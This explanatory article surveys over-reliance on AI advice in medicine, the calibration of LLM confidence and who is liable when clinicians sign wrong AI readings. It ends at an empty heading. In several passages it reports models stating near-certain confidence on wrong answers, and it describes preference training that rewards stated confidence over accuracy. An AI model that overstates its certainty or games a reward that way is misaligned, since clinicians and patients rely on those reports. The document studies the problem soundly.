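# Over-reliance on confident but wrong AI advice in medicine and other high-stakes work, and who is held responsible

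## AI advice and the professional who signs off

Over-reliance on AI means accepting its advice when that advice is wrong. This can happen wherever a person makes a decision with advice from software, such as when a doctor reads a scan, a lawyer drafts a brief, an official rules on a claim or a commander picks a target. AI advice can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and the person who receives it can often see little of how the system produced it. That person still signs off on the decision. If someone is then harmed, a further question is how much of the blame and the cost should fall on the person who signed, and how much on the people who built, bought and installed the system.

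Early research on over-reliance dealt mostly with aviation and industrial process control. When Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues reviewed it in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), only a few studies had looked at health care. But medicine is a natural place to examine both over-reliance and responsibility, because doctors sign for decisions about particular patients, and prescribing software was warning them about dangerous drug combinations years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

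### Scores, flags and written answers

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe the usual arrangement. An algorithm, typically one that has learned from past cases, uses electronic data about the patient to produce a recommendation. The clinician weighs it against the physical examination and the conversation with the patient, then either accepts it or makes a different decision. In the paper's example, a diabetes system recommends insulin based on coded records, but a doctor who knows the patient's circumstances and wishes may decide otherwise.

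National Health Service guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision. Companies also have a commercial incentive to leave the decision to clinicians, since they can bring a product to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as support for a clinician rather than as a diagnostic device.

One of the two common forms of advice is a score or a flag. An image reader, for example, computes how likely it is that a scan shows a tumour, and marks the suspicious area if the number passes a set threshold. According to Lawton and colleagues, most AI in radiology works roughly like this, highlighting areas and possible diagnoses and leaving the report to the radiologist. Other programs warn that a patient is at risk of sepsis, or that two drugs on a prescription should not be combined.

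The other form is written advice from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in fluent prose. A doctor types in a question about a patient, and the model proposes a diagnosis or treatment in a few paragraphs. Written advice can include reasons, which the doctor can check. Fluent prose also tends to sound assured, whatever its content. Calibration is how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy, and it applies to a percentage beside a scan as much as to a paragraph.

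With either form, the doctor's job changes. AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research, describes a shift from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with the clinician as "the final filter". The agency adds that this relies on people reviewing consistently, which they don't always do. They may also lack the knowledge to review well. Lawton and colleagues note that the doctor with the diabetes system may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Its recommendation may also lead the doctor to doubt their own sound judgement.

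### How many doctors use it

The best-known figure comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors. Its press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026. It combines the 72% of physicians who named at least one use of AI in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so it is fairer to compare 38% with 72%. Even that comparison is inexact, because the 2026 survey listed more uses and its results include partly completed questionnaires. These changes seem unlikely to explain a rise of 34 percentage points.

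Much of doctors' AI use is paperwork. Only 17% of physicians in the AMA survey used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The share using it to summarize medical research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%, making this the most common use. Such a summary may not mention a particular patient, but doctors usually look up the standard treatment for a condition when they are about to treat someone who has it.

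Figures from later in 2026 suggest heavier clinical use. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports on a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that has its own AI products to promote. More than half of the physicians surveyed said they used AI daily, and use was moving from administration towards clinical decisions.

Usage logs are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' written questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinicians in the study sent it about 270 million queries over that period.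 Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries, including many about treatment and management. Diagnosis made up 13.9%.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the same study, reports that it covered 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. This matters for over-reliance because a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field has the most to gain from a good answer and is probably the least able to spot a bad one. The study, three of whose authors work for OpenEvidence, counted questions but did not examine whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them, so how often doctors miss bad answers is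 unknown.

### A head CT and its four outcomes

Suppose a radiologist reads a head CT scan of a patient who has come to the emergency department with a severe headache. The treating doctors want to know whether there is bleeding inside the skull. An AI program also reads the scan, and may agree or disagree with the radiologist. The radiologist signs the report, the treating doctors act on it, and the patient later comes to harm. This case is fictional, but researchers have put very similar ones before mock juries.

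The AI is either right or wrong about the bleed, and the radiologist either follows it or overrules it, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | The radiologist follows the AI | The radiologist overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | The report is correct | The report is wrong, although the correct reading was available (under-reliance) |
| The AI is wrong | The report is wrong (over-reliance) | The report is correct, and the human check has worked |

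Appropriate reliance means following the AI in the top row and overruling it in the bottom one, but when signing, the radiologist does not know which row applies. Lawton and colleagues point out that reading the scan before looking at the AI's answer helps only when the two readings agree. When they differ, the clinician faces the same choice, with no more insight into how the AI reached its answer.

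People who review such a case afterwards may struggle to tell whether anybody made a mistake and whether the AI advice caused it. The patient's injury does not prove a mistake, since a bleed can kill even after a correct report. A wrong report that matches a wrong AI reading does not prove over-reliance either, because the radiologist might have missed the same faint bleed alone. To show that the advice caused the error, a researcher needs to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice, or how often similar radiologists make the same mistake without it.

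Wrong advice can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the program marks a bleed that does not exist, the radiologist reports it, and the patient may undergo unnecessary treatment. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the program leaves a real bleed unmarked and the radiologist misses it too.

Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each student was given nine simulated patients. Every case had a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. In a third of the cases, used for comparison, the prescribing program gave no alerts. In another third it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In the rest it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and flagged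 a safe one instead.

Without alerts, the students failed to catch the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and faulty ones raised it to 77.8%. Students also withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases after a false alert, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. They made these errors even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and even though the program had a built-in drug reference that would have given them the correct answer.

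The participants were students, not practising doctors. Each faulty case also combined a missing alert with a false one, so they may have missed some of the extra errors because the false alert drew their attention to the wrong medicine. The pattern is still clear enough to show why hospitals install such software. Correct alerts lowered the rate of missed errors by about 41 percentage points and faulty ones raised it by about 29, so a program that is usually right will prevent many more misses than it causes. Patients whose cases get faulty alerts still face a higher risk of a missed error.

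Written advice makes it harder to distinguish overlooking a problem the AI didn't flag from following wrong advice. An image-reading AI that misses a bleed leaves the scan unmarked. An LLM may instead state that there is no sign of bleeding, and a radiologist who trusts that statement misses the same bleed by following wrong advice.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Makers of medical AI usually describe their products as aids that advise professionals, who then make the decisions. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether this will be true in practice, given automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In the paper's hypothetical example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. After taking the history, examining the patient and running the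 tests, she consults a newly bought AI system, as the department's guideline requires. The decision is formally hers, but the hospital chose the system and told her to use it, and somebody else designed it.

A professional who signs off on AI advice that turns out to be wrong may be held responsible, accountable or liable, and these terms are often confused. A person is responsible for an outcome if they can properly be praised or blamed for it, accountable if they must answer for it, for instance by explaining the decision to a review board, and liable if they must pay for it in law. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of the literature on AI in health care, observes that writers often use the terms interchangeably. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, hold that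 the terms overlap but are not interchangeable. They define responsibility somewhat more broadly than above, to include each party's duties and its causal part in what happened.

The head CT example shows how the three can apply separately. Suppose the bleed was so faint that hardly any radiologist would have seen it. The hospital may still ask the radiologist to explain the report, so they are accountable, but there may be nothing to blame them for. Now suppose the radiologist barely glanced at the scan because the AI had marked nothing. The radiologist is to blame, but the hospital may pay the damages because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability). Lawton and colleagues explain that in England and Wales the claimant must first establish the employee's wrongdoing, so the clinician is still found at fault even when the employer pays. They add that clinicians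 often feel responsible for errors that were really the organisation's, and that some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress afterwards.

For now, most of the responsibility seems likely to fall on the person who signs. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* argues that the responsible clinician would be liable for a misdiagnosis because most current AI products are officially "assistive", including in the statements of intended use that regulators rely on. On this view, liability should move towards the manufacturer as systems become more autonomous.

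Overruling the AI does not protect a professional from liability either. Madeira and colleagues write that if a psychiatrist departs from an algorithm's recommendation and a patient then comes to harm, the psychiatrist may have to wait for a court to decide whether they exercised prudent judgement or negligently disregarded an available tool.

When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability had the best average rank, and 31% put them first. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a consultant psychiatrist said he would probably be liable if he followed an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm, "because I am the clinician of record." He said Jordanian law did not settle whether the hospital or the software company would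 be liable if the recommendation itself had been wrong.

His worry raises two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is when people follow confident but wrong advice that they could have checked. The second is who is held responsible for the result.

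## Calibration: whether an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy

A doctor who cannot check all of an AI's advice has to choose what to check. The AI's stated confidence can guide that choice, but only if its less confident advice is wrong more often.

A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are correct a share p of the time. Suppose an image reader gives 70% confidence to 200 of its readings. If it is calibrated, about 140 of them are right. If only 100 are right, it is overconfident, and if 180 are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is measured over groups of cases, so one wrong answer at 95% confidence does not show that a system is miscalibrated, because a calibrated system gets about one in twenty such answers wrong.

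Software often discards its confidence score before anyone sees it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a program that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. The program may compute a 52% chance that a cell is a plasma cell and a 48% chance that it is another type, but report only "plasma cell". That label could influence whether a patient starts chemotherapy.

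### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is a system that gave 200 answers at two levels of confidence.

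| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points overconfident |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points underconfident |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The system's average confidence (77.5%) is only 2.5 points above its overall accuracy (75%) because the errors in the two bins nearly cancel out. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so the errors can't cancel, but a doctor also can't tell from the ECE alone whether to trust the system more or less than its stated confidence suggests. The result also depends on where researchers draw the bins, a choice they rarely justify, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

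### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

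The system in the table has an AUROC of about 0.57. Its developers could calibrate it perfectly, with an ECE of zero, by having it display 80% instead of 95% and 70% instead of 60%. The AUROC would stay the same because the answers would still be in the same order. There would still be 20 wrong answers in the more confident group and 30 in the other.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose 2% of the patients who have a head CT at some hospital have a bleed, and a program labels every scan "2% chance of bleeding" without looking at it. The program is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the radiologist tell which patients have a bleed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result in a model trained only to reduce its calibration error. The error fell almost to zero, but the model ended up guessing at random, with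 25% accuracy.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that two LLMs were strongly overconfident on medical questions. Adjusting a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme removed most of the calibration error. But letting the models withhold their least confident answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model.

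A hospital that wants to pass on only a model's reliable answers will lose many correct ones if the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUROCs, which measure this separation, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

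Some studies use the Brier score instead of expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It reflects discrimination (whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones) as well as calibration, so it can rank systems differently from ECE. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested Claude and Gemini on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had the much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251).

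### What a flag means when the condition is rare

Many image-reading programs show a flag but no percentage. They usually come with figures for sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose the head CT program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of patients have a bleed. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have a bleed and 980 do not.

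| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Of the 67 flags, 49 are wrong, so the false discovery rate (the share of positive findings that are wrong) is about 73%. Of the 933 unflagged scans, 2 show a bleed the program missed, so the false omission rate (the share of negative findings that are wrong) is about 0.2%.

A flag from the program is 27% likely to be right, but a radiologist who has read that the program is "95% specific" may well assume the figure is 95%. Specificity is measured only among patients without a bleed, so it doesn't give the chance that a flagged patient has one. Most patients have no bleed, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are bleeds. Jurors can make the same mistake when they hear a program's error rates, which matters for the negligence cases discussed later.

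Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the program is right about 949 of the 1,000 patients, while one that never flagged anyone would be right about 980. Gitau makes the same point about bone marrow, where plasma cells may be only 1% to 15% of the cells on a slide. A program can score well by recognising the common cells and still do badly on the rare ones that decide the diagnosis.

### How to get a confidence level from an LLM

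An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. How well this confidence matches accuracy can differ greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), an early test on US medical licensing questions, reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it assigned an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the answers to which it assigned a similar probability.

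Asking a model for a percentage is simpler than using its token probabilities, but the reply is usually less informative. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with nine LLMs on 2,522 licensing questions. The models' typical stated confidence was 90 to 100 out of 100, although their accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. In distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the model, and token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87. GPT-4o did best on both measures. Its answers were right 98% of the time when its token probability was above the best cut-off, and 66% of the time when it was below.

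Doctors can rarely use token probabilities, however. Some companies do not release them, and the probability of a single answer letter has no obvious equivalent when the reply is three paragraphs long. Another method, which works with any model and any kind of answer, is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the replies agree. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, an earlier study of open-ended clinical cases found AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 for this method. Repeating each question takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

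### Why training can raise confidence

LLMs tend to be better calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict a huge body of text, than at the end of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining favours calibration. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. The paper cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

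Some of that later training uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the LLM learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state more confidence. They attached a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low confidence score to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. An LLM trained with such a reward model can earn a higher reward by stating more confidence, without getting more answers right. The LLMs that Leng and colleagues tested did state higher confidence after preference training than before.

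These were small models by today's standards, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found something similar with a different training method. It compared three versions of one model. The original and a version trained to imitate example answers were reasonably well calibrated, while a version that also had preference training was not.

The way LLMs are tested also encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering,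 so it should abstain and score 0. With a 95% chance, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) show that AI models often choose a medical answer even when all the ones offered are wrong. They took 500 medical exam questions and replaced the right option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option more often than the other models, but only 38% of the time. GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time, though its average stated confidence fell to 69%, from 81% on the original questions. The small open model LLaMA-3-8B stated 97% confidence on average, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. The test is a little unfair, because a question can contain all the information a doctor would need and lack only the right option. Even so, a model that states 97%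 confidence when every medical answer offered is wrong gives the reader no warning of the error.

### Why calibration can fail on new patients

Calibration depends on both the system and the cases it is used on. Suppose the developers of the head CT program test it at a specialist centre where 20% of patients have a bleed. Of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 40, so 82% of its flags are right, and the developers have it print "82%" beside each flag. A general hospital where only 2% of patients have a bleed then buys the program. As the earlier table shows, only 27% of its flags are right there. The program's stated confidence is now far too high, though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

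In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, for instance because the new hospital has different scanners or its patients have different illnesses. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a review of research on AI that reads medical images and text, reports that these systems are consistently overconfident and that their calibration gets worse on data unlike their training data. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) warns that its calibration improvements may not carry over to patient groups or scan types outside its tests.

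A system's average results can also hide a group of cases on which it does badly. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that was, if anything, underconfident overall. Under most conditions it was right every time, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. But on cases of moderate Alzheimer's-type disease with conflicting signs of depression, it was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%. That result rests on nine answers, so the exact figures mean little, but it illustrates how a hospital could find nothing wrong with a system's overall calibration and still give doctors misleading confidence figures for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

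### Recent results on medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 2,000 exam-style questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
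| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, so a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an ECE of 0.10 does not imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions, contrary to what Boie and colleagues suggest.

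Tahermazandarani and colleagues used questions from the same collection and did report whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, answering 82.8% correctly with an average confidence of 80.9%. GPT-4o was right 78.4% of the time at 90.9% confidence. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right about half the time at 98.7% confidence. Adding a warning that clinical details might be missing barely changed any model's confidence.

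Results with medical images are worse. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. The confidence scores of all three models tested were no better than chance at separating fractures from healthy wrists. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models were about as confident on cases that dermatologists found difficult as on easy ones. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a specialist would miss many of the cases that most need one. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical images was overconfident. Larger models were no less overconfident, and overconfidence was greater on open-ended questions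 than on those with fixed options.

Few studies use real patients' outcomes. One that does, *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, tested an LLM's predictions of a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The LLM's average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. It wrongly rated patients as low-risk no more often than the two specialists did, and usually less often, but mainly because it tended not to rate patients as low-risk at all.

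Most of these models are now old, and tests of newer ones come mainly from outside medicine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on financial material. On simple questions about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and stated about 98% confidence. On harder questions involving several documents, it still stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the harder questions when it received only the relevant documents.

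Newer models can also be good at declining to answer, so exam-style training has not made overconfident guessing inevitable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that includes health, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon does this in only 4% of such cases and otherwise gives a partial answer or none. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, at 79%, but is more likely to answer wrongly when it doesn't get a question right. Its net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, implies that it answers wrongly in a little over half of those cases.

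Developers seldom publish calibration results, so it is hard to say how well calibrated the newest models would be on clinical questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Confidence without a number

A doctor who asks an LLM a question usually gets no numerical estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and has to judge its reliability from its wording, detail and tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 301 adults in the United States, most without expertise in the subjects, 40 questions each, with an LLM's answer and explanation for every question. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, and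 the researchers compared these estimates with the models' own token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two better, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to participants.

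In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, as they should. But longer explanations raised confidence whether or not the answer was right, and did not help participants spot mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, a difference too small to matter. A doctor may therefore trust a detailed paragraph more than a single line, even if the extra detail is no evidence that the answer is right.

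The study probably exaggerates how far people overestimate LLMs in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. The models they tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also now out of date. Doctors can check a medical explanation against their own knowledge, which these participants mostly could not do, but they are less able to do so when they ask about fields other than their own, as they often do on OpenEvidence.

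Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. From the second experiment, they selected participants' responses to explanations whose wording happened to match. In these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better answer, though doctors often have one. Later experiments, covered in the section on appropriate reliance, test what people do when the confidence scores they see are wrong.

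## Over-reliance: accepting advice that is wrong

Over-reliance is easy to count in an experiment because it occurs whenever a person accepts wrong advice. One explanation is automation bias, an idea from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes its formal definition as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People use the machine's answer instead of looking for information and thinking it through themselves.

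On this definition, bias depends on how someone reaches a decision, not on whether the decision is right. A radiologist who barely glances at a scan and signs a correct AI reading has shown automation bias, although nobody is harmed. Another radiologist might study the scan, find no reason to doubt the AI's reading, and sign it. If the reading is wrong, that radiologist has over-relied on the AI but may not have been biased.

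*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Most research showed that people did better overall with decision support, but wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% after wrong advice. Many later experiments report much bigger effects, partly because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

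### Complacency and trust

Complacency overlaps with automation bias. Goddard and colleagues describe complacency as insufficient monitoring of the automation's output. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a real drug mix-up that shows the difference. A hospital patient was due to receive Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse noticed that the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet did not match the patient's medication record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient got diltiazem, a heart drug, and had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat the next morning.

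The nurse compared the screen with the record, saw the conflict, and still favoured the screen. This was bias rather than complacency, because a complacent nurse would not have compared them. A reminder to check might help a complacent nurse, but this one had already checked and needed a reason to doubt the machine. Most experiments record only the final answer, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish bias from complacency.

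People's attitudes to AI don't always predict whether they follow its advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had produced all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. But their final diagnoses were no more accurate than when they thought it came from a radiologist, and wrong advice misled them about as much under either label. If a hospital surveys its doctors and finds them sceptical of AI, they may still over-rely on it.

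### A tool that is right 95% of the time

If a doctor follows a tool that is right 95% of the time and it is wrong about a patient, the doctor's mistake may be due to bias or bad luck, depending on what else the doctor knew or could easily have found out.

Say the question has two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed. The doctor alone is right 80% of the time, and the doctor and the tool make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

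| | Doctor alone is right | Doctor alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 760 | 190 |
| Tool is wrong | 40 | 10 |

The doctor's and the tool's answers differ in 230 cases, and the tool is right in 190 of them, or 83%. A doctor with no other information should therefore follow the tool even when their own view differs, which reduces their errors from 200 to 50 in 1,000 cases. In 40 of those 50 cases, they will have given up a correct view, and anyone who reviews one of the 40 afterwards will see a doctor who was right but deferred to a machine. But deferring to a usually better source was reasonable and the best policy available, so the wrong answer was bad luck.

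The conclusion changes if the doctor is more accurate than the tool on this kind of case. If the doctor is right 98% of the time on a certain type of scan, the tool is right in only 28% of disagreements, and a doctor who knows this should usually keep their own view. The conclusion also changes if the 95% accuracy figure does not apply to the advice in question. For example, only 27% of the head CT program's flags were right, so a doctor who follows one because the program is "95% accurate" has misread a statistic rather than shown automation bias or had bad luck.

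The remaining possibility is that the doctor could have caught the error but did not check. If a two-minute check would have shown that the tool was wrong, and a mistake could kill the patient, then skipping the check is automation bias as defined above. It is also automation bias in the 95% of cases where the tool is right. But a doctor who skips the check a hundred times will be right about 95 times, so experience will do little to correct the habit.

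Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested what doctors do when they can see evidence against an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients who had a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw the result after each decision, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

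The doctors' own choices made the labels look true. They treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often, so on average about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. To discover that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so recovery rates no longer differed between the groups. The 118 doctors, none of whom had taken part in the first experiment, still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, although the correct rating was 0 for both groups.

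Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have been deferring sensibly, since they knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. That is a fair defence of the decisions to treat, especially early on, but a weaker one of the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing whether 60 patients recovered. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked about attitudes to AI and how reliable this AI had seemed. Neither predicted how closely the doctors' treatment decisions followed the labels, which fits what Gaube and colleagues found about trust.

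### Two measures of reliance

Researchers can measure reliance directly by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Two commonly used rates come from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues.

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

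Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Ideally, both rates would be 100%. Low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance, and low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance.

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI both start out right or both start out wrong, which keeps the rates from depending too heavily on how good the AI is. But low relative self-reliance does not prove automation bias, since the doctor in the table above, who sensibly followed the tool in every disagreement, would score 0%.

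### Why people accept wrong advice

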